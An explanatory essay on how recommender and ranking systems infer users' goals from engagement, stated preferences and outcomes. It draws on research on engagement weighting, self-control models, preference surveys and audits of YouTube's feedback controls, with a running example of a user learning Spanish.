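# How ranking algorithms can learn what their users are trying to achieve

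## What does a recommender need to know about its user's goals?

A recommender, or ranking algorithm, is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as social network posts, videos, songs, job advertisements or exercises in a learning app. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. This is useful because people can't search for a news event they haven't heard of, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024). But without a query, the recommender needs other evidence of what the person wants.

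Early recommenders asked people to rate things. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for filtering Usenet discussion boards, collected ratings that readers gave with a single keystroke, and Netflix started out with star ratings. Most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommenders. So designers turned to things people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. Since then, most of the evidence has come from engagement, meaning recorded interaction such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. Engagement predicts fairly well what a person will do next, but it is a much poorer guide to what they are trying to achieve.

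### From billions of items to one screen

Scoring every item for every visitor would take a large platform too much computation, so it works in stages. Meta (2023) describes them for Explore, the part of Instagram where people go to discover something new. In the first stage, retrieval, several methods that need little computation each pick hundreds of candidates from billions of items. One of these methods uses two neural networks. One network turns data about the user into an embedding (a list of numbers), the other does the same for each item, and training makes the two lists more similar when the user is likely to engage with the item. The system then looks up the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. A lightweight model narrows down the thousands of candidates, a heavier one scores the best 100, and a few rules then remove harmful items or break up runs of posts by one author.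 Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) shows that Instagram still used stages of this kind in 2025.

The heavier model predicts how likely the person is to click each surviving item, like it, ask to see less of it, and so on. A formula then combines the predictions into a ranking score:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f_k(u,i)$$

Each of the $K$ signals $f_k(u,i)$ is a number about user $u$ and item $i$. It is usually the predicted probability that $u$ will react to $i$ in a particular way, though it can also be something like the credibility of the source. The platform gives signal $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is negative for reactions the platform treats as bad. Instagram (2020) described a score that multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, after raising each to the power of its weight. Taking the logarithm of that score gives a weighted sum of the log probabilities.

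X, formerly Twitter, also ranks its main feed by a weighted combination of predicted reactions, and in August 2026 it released the weights. A like counts for 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a press of "not interested" −43 and a report −234, according to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. Platforms adjust their weights often, so these figures may not stay current. Twitter had already revised an earlier set by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of Twitter's 2023 formula.

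Ana, an invented user, wants to be able to hold a conversation in Spanish by June, and late in the evening she watches comedy clips. Suppose X's model predicts a 20% chance that she will like a certain comedy clip and a 2% chance that she will reply to it. For a recording of two people ordering lunch in Spanish, it predicts 5% and 1%. For each item, it predicts a 0.2% chance that she will press "not interested". On those three terms alone, the clip scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 − 43 × 0.002 = 0.114, and the recording scores −0.011. The clip therefore ranks higher, even if all the predictions are accurate.

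Ana could press "not interested" on a few comedy clips. If that raised the predicted chance of her doing it again from 0.2% to 1%, the comedy clip's score would drop to −0.23 and the Spanish recording would rank above it. Many cookery videos would also rank above it, because her feedback on comedy contains no information about Spanish.

The recording may not even be scored. If Ana's history is all comedy, her embedding will be close to those of comedy clips, and retrieval will mostly return more of them. Changing the ranking weights can't promote an item that wasn't retrieved, so a recommender has to use the goal in both retrieval and ranking.

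The weights also have a purpose, which is in effect set by whoever picks the metric they are tuned to improve. Meta's engineers describe tuning them by Bayesian optimization, an automated search that tries settings on live users and looks for those that raise a chosen metric while keeping other metrics within limits. Ana's goal of learning Spanish could enter the formula as another $f_k$ (the predicted contribution of an item to her goal) or as a different set of weights for her. Both options require data about the goal, and a log of likes and replies is a poor source of it.

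### What Ana wants

The word "wants" covers several things that a ranking can serve separately. A goal is a state the user is trying to bring about, and Ana's is to hold a conversation in Spanish by June. An interest is a liking for a topic, without trying to achieve anything. Ana may enjoy films from Madrid, and she certainly enjoys comedy. She also has momentary wishes, such as wanting to laugh at eleven at night. Satisfaction is how content she is the next morning with how she spent that hour.

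Any of these can happen without the others. Ana may be glad she watched the comedy because she needed the rest, even though it didn't improve her Spanish. She may resent a pronunciation drill that helped her a lot. A feed full of travel videos about Seville, narrated in English, would match her interest in Spain but leave her no better at speaking Spanish. This last case matters most for recommenders because they are good at finding items on the topic a person asked for, but those items may not help the person reach a goal.

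A system that is meant to help therefore has two things to learn. One is what the goal is. For Ana that includes the deadline, her present level, the fact that she cares about speaking more than reading, and how much of her evening she is willing to give up for it. (Perhaps not much. A recommender that abolished the comedy would have misunderstood her too.)

The other is whether a given item advanced the goal, and this is a question about cause. Write $G$ for the event that Ana can hold her conversation in June. The contribution of item $i$ is then

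$$P(G \text{ if Ana gets } i) - P(G \text{ if Ana does not get } i),$$

where everything else about Ana stays the same. For a single recording this difference is minute. Nobody can observe both halves of it for the same person, and the outcome arrives once, months later. In practice any system will have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about.

### Three channels, and what each costs

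Settings such as buttons, sliders and topic menus are the oldest way for users to tell a recommender what they want. Users can express interests through them, but can express a goal only if a designer foresaw it and built a control for it. A "learn a language" option would convey part of Ana's goal, while a "show more" button under a Spanish video would convey only that she wants more of the same. Neither would show whether last week's videos helped. Settings also take effort to use, and users have to guess at their effects. People who run recommenders told the Partnership on AI workshop that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. The workshop's organisers suspected that poor design was partly to blame, since it is hard to tell what "see less often" will do. Even if ten times as many people used the controls, most users would still have the default settings.

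A written request can convey much more than a menu choice. "I want to hold a conversation in Spanish by June; I can order food but I freeze when anyone answers" states the goal, the deadline and the obstacle, and no menu is likely to have an entry for it. Large platforms have begun to take some instruction about content, as with the "Tune Your Algorithm" feature in Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*. But Ana has to work out what she wants, put it into words, disclose it to a company and remember to revise it. She also writes the request before she sees the items, so however good it is, she would have to come back and report whether they worked.

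How Ana uses a product can show her progress, but it reveals little about her purpose. When she answers a question correctly in a learning app, she produces evidence of progress without extra effort, but somebody cramming for a written exam would give the same answer. A video feed provides weaker evidence because watching a clip has no correct answer, so the platform is left with viewing time. Relying on these signals also reduces the user's privacy, and she can't correct a wrong inference that she never sees.

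*Who does not like dinosaurs* (2020), a paper from Microsoft, describes a general trade-off between the richness of the signal and the user's time and effort. Products can soften this trade-off by combining different kinds of feedback. Meta, for example, treats abandoning a recommended video after a few seconds as a sign of disinterest and combines it with presses of "Show More" and "Show Less". For Ana, the natural mix would be an occasional sentence stating her goal, with correct answers used to track it in between.

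### Explicit is not the same as clear

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on four scales. A signal can be impulsive or deliberative, depending on the user's state of mind, and effortless or onerous to give. The user may state a preference outright, or the platform may infer it from behaviour. A signal can also be ambiguous or clear, depending on how confident we can be that it measures what it is meant to measure.

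The institute's own examples are hard to place on a single scale from bad clicks to good surveys. It counts purchases and upvotes as stated preferences but also as ambiguous, since people buy on impulse. Commenting takes effort, but people comment on things they like and on things they hate. Even following an account is ambiguous, because some users follow accounts they disapprove of to keep an eye on them.

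Calling a signal clear also requires saying what it is evidence of. If Ana moves a slider to "more Spanish", that is clear evidence that she would like the topic, but no evidence that she is learning. The institute lists long-term retention, whether users keep coming back, among its clear signals. But Ana might come back every night until December for the comedy, so her return would not show that she is learning. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) recounts a 2014 keynote in which Neil Hunt of Netflix raised the same difficulty. He said the company's key metric, people watching films, could not distinguish a user who gets value from the service from one with an addiction.

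### How this became an alignment problem

Ekstrand and Willemsen use "behaviorism" to mean building and judging recommenders by what users do while ignoring what they say. They do not deny that this works, and they cite another researcher's view, based on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that inferred signals beat explicit ones "almost always". They then discuss possible exceptions, including eating better, changing one's taste in music and choosing the next task from a to-do list. In each case, the person may want to stop acting as before, and a system trained on past behaviour will reinforce that behaviour.

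They also had a working example, an energy-saving recommender that Starke, Willemsen and Snijders had built on a Rasch scale. The scale orders measures by difficulty (switching off the lights is easy, while buying an efficient washing machine is hard) and also places each person on it by ability. The system can then suggest measures within the person's reach and treat harder ones as later goals. The design shows that a goal gives a recommender a direction and an estimate of how far along the user is. Providing these was easier here than it would be on a general video site, because the goal was built into the product.

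In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* applied the idea to general-purpose feeds. In one of its proposals, users would describe long-term goals in ordinary language, such as "become more physically fit", and the recommender would slightly adjust its choices to make success more likely. In another, users would receive a monthly summary of how their time divided between, say, politics, sport, entertainment and education, enter their ideal distribution, and have the system steer towards it. The second proposal is attractive because it is easy to check whether the actual shares match the ideal ones. But the shares only show which topics users spend time on, not whether that time helps them reach their goals. Ana could ask for 30% Spanish, receive exactly 30%, and spend all of it reading English subtitles.

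In AI research, the alignment problem is how to get a system to act on the intentions or values of the people it serves when nobody can write down the right action for every case. Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders already had this problem, because enormous engineering effort went into raising clicks and time spent, which they believed were only weakly correlated with what users care about. A later study of 715 X users, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), suggests the same. Vendrov and Nixon also saw recommenders, with their billions of users, as a way to practise learning people's values from language and scarce feedback, a task they expected far more capable future AI to share. They estimated the size of this benefit but said they had very little confidence in their numbers.

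One commenter thought there was little evidence that recommenders harm anybody. In 2021 the authors added a note agreeing that the evidence was weak and speculative, but maintaining that their main argument did not depend on it. The same commenter worried that people asked for their considered judgment would strip out all the "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using the product. It is easy to imagine Ana doing this with the comedy slider on a Sunday afternoon. An engineer on Netflix's recommender objected that he did not know how one would measure alignment with users' interests, and that without a measurement nobody could tell whether things were improving. This looks like the harder objection, because a user can state a goal without providing a way to measure progress toward it.

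Vendrov and Nixon then joined Stray and others to write *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which describes what companies had done. Its standard example is clickbait. Early systems ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded lurid headlines. Designers added the time a reader spent on the page, and later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. The paper criticizes companies for fixing such problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and warns that a fix can cause new harm. For example, optimizing for time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. One of the paper's suggestions is similar to the monthly summary: users look back over a month of recommendations and rate how well these matched their goals.

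The group had grown to include Ekstrand and staff of Meta, Google and Spotify by the time it published its synthesis, as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024. In it, Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in normal use that people *think* correlates with value, and they warn that a metric tends to drift away from its meaning once a system optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). Their list of open problems includes controls that people will use and optimization for long-term outcomes. They also describe a partial remedy already in use, which is to ask a small fraction of users whether an item was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and rank on the predictions. This adds one more $f_k$ to the formula above and brings Ana's satisfaction into the score, but she could honestly answer "yes" for a comedy clip as well as for a Spanish lesson.

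## When clicks and stated wishes disagree, which shows what the user wants?

Suppose Ana watches nine comedy clips one evening, then says in a survey that she would rather have stopped after five. Her viewing and her answer give the recommender conflicting evidence about what she wants. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, and stated preferences, which people report. They have usually trusted the choices, because people don't always act on what they say and sometimes say what they think the questioner wants to hear. A recommender that ranks by engagement also relies on choices.

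### A user in two parts

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A well-meaning host could get this wrong, and so could a platform that didn't care about advertising money. The paper therefore assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy but sees only what they do.

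Their user has a deliberate part, which plans ahead, and an impulsive part, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. Items arrive one after another, under these rules:

1. While the deliberate part still wants items, each is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Every item, wanted or not, costs $W$, the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
2. After each item, the deliberate part wants another with probability $q$. Otherwise it has had enough, and later items are worth nothing to it.
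3. Each item appeals to the impulsive part with probability $p$. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item, whatever the deliberate part wants.
4. If it doesn't, the deliberate part decides whether to stay, and it leaves if it has had enough.

The deliberate part also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive part will do there.

A session therefore has a wanted stretch, sometimes followed by an unwanted one. The wanted stretch lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v - W$. The unwanted stretch lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$. Adding these up gives the expected value of the session to the user, $S$, and its expected length, $T$:

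$$S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Take $W=1$, $\bar v=2$ and $q=0.8$, and let the platform try content with a higher and higher $p$, which the researchers call its "moreishness":

| $p$ | Items watched ($T$) | Value to the user ($S$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
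| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the first four rows, the user gets the same five good items, and every item after those leaves her worse off by 1. Her sessions double in length, which looks like success to the platform, until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to heavy users who one day announce that they are deleting their accounts.

If $p=0$ and $q=8/9$, the user again watches nine items on average, but she wants all of them, and the session is worth 9 to her instead of 1. A platform that records only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

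Engagement and value can also separate without any lapse of self-control. If $p$ stays at 0 but the average value of an item falls to 1.5 and $q$ rises to 0.875, the user watches eight items instead of five, and the session is worth 4 instead of 5. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. This matters a good deal for goals, because Ana could be perfectly disciplined and still lose evenings to a channel that spreads one explanation of the past tense over eight clips.

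Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is still close to the best policy when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A platform also shouldn't remove everything moreish, because fun items are often good ones. If the average value in the example rises with moreishness $p$ as $2+p$, the best $p$ is about 0.55, which makes the session worth about 6.5.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the deliberate part's preferences are the user's real ones. The researchers adopt this as their point of view, and nothing in the equations supports it. The second is that the user correctly estimates what a visit will be worth. If Ana overestimates her self-control tonight, she may open the app when she would be better off staying away.

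*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to examine whether a user like Ana could retrain her feed by being choosy. In this version, the deliberate part decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive part determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm learns what kind of user it has from what she starts. Say that comedy holds Ana for ten minutes on average and Spanish for four, and that she always accepts Spanish. For an algorithm that maximizes viewing time to favor Spanish, she has to accept fewer than 40% of the comedy clips it offers, because $0.4\times 10=4$. With each refusal, she gives up some fun now for a better feed later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the necessary horizon can be long. Users with shorter horizons end up adapting to the algorithm's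 objective. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click that brings no benefit in itself, shortens the necessary horizon considerably, which is an argument, at least in theory, for giving users buttons to send one.

### Predicting a click and inferring a wish

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument beyond feeds with the example of a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It always replaces the milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to limit himself by buying only small bags. Because he finishes them, the pantry orders larger ones, which leaves him worse off even though it predicts very accurately what he will eat.

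The researchers call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but must infer it from the behaviour it helped to produce. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn echo times into distances only because physicists know how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting behavioural data requires a similar theory of how wishes turn into actions, but people rarely notice this because the meaning of a click seems obvious. More data won't fix the problem, since a million more of Ana's evenings would improve the forecast of her next click without showing whether she was glad she clicked.

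Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan audited Facebook's News Feed. It ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower for users in India, even after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the posts. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts by both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's ranking of potential new friends, where people choose more slowly, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Quick, automatic reactions could plausibly explain the whole pattern, though the two Facebook rankings also differ in other ways.

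*The Inversion Problem* also recommends the partial remedy described earlier, surveying a few users and predicting everyone else's answers. The researchers admit that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences, meaning what people would choose if they chose more deliberately.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tried something very close to this remedy. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much each person would *actually* want to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained models to predict a person's two ratings for ten of the articles from how inclined that person was to read each of the other 42 now or save it for later.

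In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the same 42 posts. Each then received one recommendation, either the article with the highest predicted "actual" rating, the one with the highest predicted "ideal" rating, or a random one. Both models beat the random choice on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

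| | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the "ideal" article also offered to pay about a fifth more per month for the service. So the two targets differ, and a platform that counted only clicks and enjoyment would have picked the one that readers later judged worse.

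Participants gave that judgment immediately after reading a single article, which the researchers had them read whether or not they had chosen it. The articles included personal finance tips and a paternity scandal, and someone who thinks she ought to prefer the tips may also think she ought to say they left her better off. Nobody in the main experiment stated an ideal; the models estimated it from participants' reactions, using what other people had said. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the method widely, but it falls short of letting users decide.

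For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter.

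Overall, readers preferred the engagement ranking's choices, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed's choices by 0.18. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). It also left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). All these effects are modest except the one on anger. Readers' choice of accounts alone can't explain the differences, because the chronological feed already reflects whom they follow.

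The researchers then simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant had said yes to seeing more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if no, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted also favoured the readers' own political side. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Agan and colleagues had found that stated wishes reduced favouritism by race and religion, so Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. They avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile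 tweets.

About half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement ranking, and civil posts by opponents may have been scarce among the twenty. A platform would have far more posts to choose from. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the experiment can't show how people would behave after a month of using it.

Later evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that the news feeds participants arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than random orderings did. If that holds more widely, engagement can be a worse guide than chance to the news people say they want. The participants' own feeds contained about as much material from across the political divide as the engagement-maximizing feed, which is more reassuring than the Twitter result. But Ziv Epstein, first author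 of the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, told Stanford HAI that his group's browser extension, which re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

### The case for following behaviour

Stated wishes are often aspirational, like Ana's on a Sunday afternoon, so people who trust behaviour are reasonably suspicious of them. Wishes are also hard to express. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared people who told an AI system their preferences in written prompts with people who showed them through choices. Two choices had as much predictive value as a prompt, largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. People also misjudged which method worked better, and often picked the less accurate one. Stated wishes are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an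 audit of six months of activity on one news app, found that stated preferences covered readers' main interests but not the full range of what they read.

People also keep coming back to feeds ranked by engagement, although anyone who disliked them enough could leave. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Other platforms have typically found that engagement ranking also brings people back on more days.

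But coming back shows only that the feed beats whatever else Ana could do at eleven at night, not that it beats a different feed. In the worked example, the user with $p=0.8$ returns every evening for a session worth 1, although the same five good items without the hook would be worth 5. A chronological feed is also a weak comparison, because it doesn't select for quality. Ellis and Huang's subjects chose deliberately, in an experiment. Their result is a good reason to let Ana choose between two sample videos instead of making her write an essay, but a much weaker reason to trust what she taps when she is tired.

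### The case for following considered statements

Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that discovering what people prefer takes "introspection and discussion" as well as watching them choose. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies his point to recommenders. It also describes an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. They found clear evidence of self-control problems, with people using more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. Setting a limit is also behaviour, so anyone who trusts only behaviour has to explain why watching a tenth clip shows a preference and setting the limit doesn't. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that designers need psychology as well as data, because an algorithm that learns from biased decisions will fail to reflect what users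 prefer.

A user's "considered statement" depends on who asks and how. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes, and 29% preferred the baseline feed. When a structured form replaced the interview, the split was 33% to 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The young adults who arranged their own news said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, but the feeds they made were no more politically diverse than the engagement-maximizing one. It is unclear whether the general wish or the arrangement was their considered statement. Asking more than once, on different days, and checking a general wish against particular items can reduce this problem.

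Users' statements are also better evidence of their goals than of how to reach them. Ana is close to the final authority on whether she wants to hold a conversation by June, but she is guessing when she says that grammar videos will get her there.

### The case for judging by outcomes

A user's clicks and stated wishes can both be wrong. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who discover their preferences by consuming things. They learn if their experiences vary enough, but if they mostly see things that go together, new experiences repeat old information and a mistaken belief can persist. If Ana has only ever seen travel videos and grammar drills, she can't know whether she would enjoy talking to a stranger in Spanish. Her clicks and her stated wishes both come from the same narrow experience, so comparing them won't reveal a mistake. Testing whether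 she can hold a conversation in June doesn't depend on either.

Measuring the outcome is the right way to test the means to a goal like Ana's, but the recommender still has to ask her, or guess from her behaviour, whether conversation is the outcome that counts. Measuring the outcome can also miss harm done along the way. A feed of nothing but drills might get her through the conversation in June and put her off Spanish for life. And much of what people watch serves no further goal. If Ana watches a comedy clip just to laugh, her behaviour and her view the next morning are about all the evidence there is.

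When a user has a goal, her stated wishes, outcomes and clicks conflict less than the dispute suggests, because each shows something different. Her stated wishes establish her goal and how much she will give up for it, and outcomes show whether the recommended items are helping. Clicks show what she will tolerate along the way, which a recommender also needs to know because she can't learn from a lesson she never opens.

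### Paternalism and who sets the balance

Calling some of Ana's behaviour a lapse could be seen as paternalistic, because a video company would be deciding that laughing at eleven at night isn't what she really wants. The objection has some force. If Ana can't check the company's claims about her "deliberate self", the company can use them to justify nearly anything.

Khambatta and colleagues reply that ordinary nudging pushes everyone towards what a planner thinks best, whereas their method aims at each person's own ideals. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe the same dilemma in economics. Leaving people alone respects their differences but does little about their mistakes, while nudging corrects mistakes but assumes that the same behaviour is good for everyone. They propose an algorithm that acts as a thought partner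 and helps a person get closer to what she would choose on full reflection. This defence works if the person does the reflecting. If a company predicts the result and ranks by it, as in the Khambatta experiment, it has only replaced a guess about Ana's impulses with a guess about her ideals, which she would need to be able to see and overrule.

Ranking by engagement also requires a judgement about which actions show what users want. X's weights count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, and nothing in users' behaviour shows that this ratio is correct. Every feed depends on such a judgement, so a company can't avoid paternalism by not asking users what they want.

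This is a good reason to let users set the balance, and Khambatta and colleagues suggest that policymakers encourage companies to do so. A person might ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, whatever her clicks suggest. But this approach has limits. How much comedy Ana sees is her own business, but a feed that hides her political opponents' posts and shows her attacks on them also affects other people. Milli and colleagues broke ties against hostile tweets, which brought in a value that the participants had not asked for. It may be a good value, but it needs its own public justification. Companies also have a reason to resist giving users control, since most of them earn more when people stay longer. And since so few users change the settings, the company would still set the balance for most of them.

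## Do buttons, sliders and settings change what people are shown?

People who use a setting can rarely tell whether it worked. Ana presses "not interested" under a comedy clip, the clip disappears, and the next evening she sees other comedy clips. Pressing the button may have hidden only that clip, or it may have cut her comedy from thirty clips to ten. She can't know, because she never sees the feed she would have had without pressing it. Researchers can make that comparison, and they have found that the buttons on YouTube and TikTok reduce unwanted videos. But their estimates of the reduction from the same button range from about a tenth to nearly nine tenths.

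### What each control alters

| What it alters | Examples | What Ana could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One item | Hide a post, delete a video from the watch history | Remove a clip she regrets watching |
| An author or topic | Follow, mute, "don't recommend channel", keyword filters | Follow a Spanish teacher |
| A weight in the ranking score | A slider for popular or recent items | Ask for less popular videos |
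| Time spent | A daily limit, a reminder to take a break | Stop after twenty minutes |
| The whole ranking | A chronological feed, a choice between rankings | See only accounts she follows, newest post first |

"Not interested" and "dislike" fall somewhere between the first two rows. Ana might mean this clip, this comedian or comedy in general, and the platform has to decide which.

A slider lets a user set her own weight $w_k$ in the ranking score. It only works if the platform has a signal $f_k$ for the thing she wants to adjust. Popularity and age are easy to measure, but whether people in a video speak slowly enough for Ana is harder. A platform would have to build that signal before it could offer the slider.

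A time limit doesn't change the ranking. It would help the impulsive viewer in Kleinberg's model by cutting off the unwanted end of a session, but a viewer who wants to learn Spanish and is shown comedy wouldn't get any more Spanish.

A chronological feed uses no predictions. Bluesky, a social network, also lets anyone publish a custom feed, a program that picks and orders posts for its subscribers. Ana could subscribe to a feed of posts in simple Spanish if somebody had built one and shared her idea of "simple".

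### What happens after a tap

A press of "not interested" can affect later recommendations in several ways, and a platform may use any combination of them:

1. The app hides the item. Nothing else has to change.
2. The platform adds a filter. It puts the item, its author or near-copies on a list of things not to show Ana, and strikes them out before they reach her screen. "Near-copy" can mean that two items' embeddings are closer than some threshold.
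3. The press becomes part of Ana's history, which the models use as input. Retrieval may then return less comedy, and the ranking model may raise its estimate of the chance that she will press the button again.
4. The press becomes a training label. Each time the platform shows somebody an item, it stores what it knew about the person and the item, with a 1 if the person pressed the button and a 0 if not. A model trained on these records predicts the probability of a press for items that people haven't seen yet.

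The ranking score then includes this prediction with a negative weight, such as X's −43. The comedy clip in the earlier example got 0.2 from its predicted likes and replies, so its score turns negative once the predicted chance of a press exceeds 0.2/43, or about 0.47%. The weight has to be this large to matter because people rarely press the button, which makes the predicted probabilities tiny.

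One press among billions hardly changes the trained model, so Ana's press changes her own feed mainly through the filter and her history. But everyone's presses together can improve the ranking, even for people who never use the button. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from internal Facebook documents. Facebook trained a "p(dislike)" model on light negative feedback, such as taps on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but the change still produced a 3.3% rise in answers to a survey question on whether posts were worth users' time, and cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%.

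This shared learning also gives people a reason to misuse buttons that are meant to express only their own wishes. Some users report or block posts to make them rank lower for everyone else, and some platforms have responded by limiting how much these signals count.

### Two audits of YouTube

YouTube doesn't publish how it combines these steps, so outsiders have to press the buttons and watch what happens. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, did this with volunteers for *Does this button work?* (2022). The volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group. In four of the groups, the button sent YouTube a different message: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In a control group the button sent nothing, and another group saw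 no button.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 people from December 2021 to June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs. A recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

In the control group, 39% of the pairs were bad. The rate was 35% for "dislike" and for "not interested", 28% for removal from the history and 22% for "don't recommend channel". These rates come from Tubefilter (2022). The 39% is a share of judged pairs, though Tubefilter described it as a share of participants. Mozilla used a model to pick out pairs for the assistants to judge, so the 39% is much higher than the rate a user would notice, and the figures are mainly useful for comparing the buttons. Across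 all recommendations in the control group, Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the bad rate at about 2.3%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 scripted accounts instead of people. Each account watched up to half an hour of each of 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the American political right. The account then spent 40 rounds trying to get rid of the topic by one method, such as pressing "not interested" on the first video about it on the home page. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the home page and beside a playing video, before and after these attempts.

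| Control | Volunteers' accounts: bad recommendations prevented | Scripted accounts: fall in the topic's share of the home page |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones |

Among accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose by 32%. The percentages for scripted accounts are rough, because each method had only five accounts per topic. Each account had ten recommendations, so a single video changes a topic's share by two percentage points. That is too little to explain the result for "not interested", which significantly reduced all four topics. Among accounts that had watched criticism of religion, it cut the topic from 42% of the home page to 2%.

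The two audits had nearly the same result for "don't recommend channel". Their results differed most for "not interested", which came last in one and first in the other.

Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Mozilla's volunteers each rejected about five videos, on any subject, over as much as seven months. The scripted accounts pressed the button up to 40 times on a single topic within a few hours. If each press of "not interested" slightly lowers the estimate of someone's interest in a topic, the effect will be hard to see after one press but obvious after forty. Blocking a channel works at once, but it removes only that channel. An audit that varied the number of presses could test whether repetition explains the difference.

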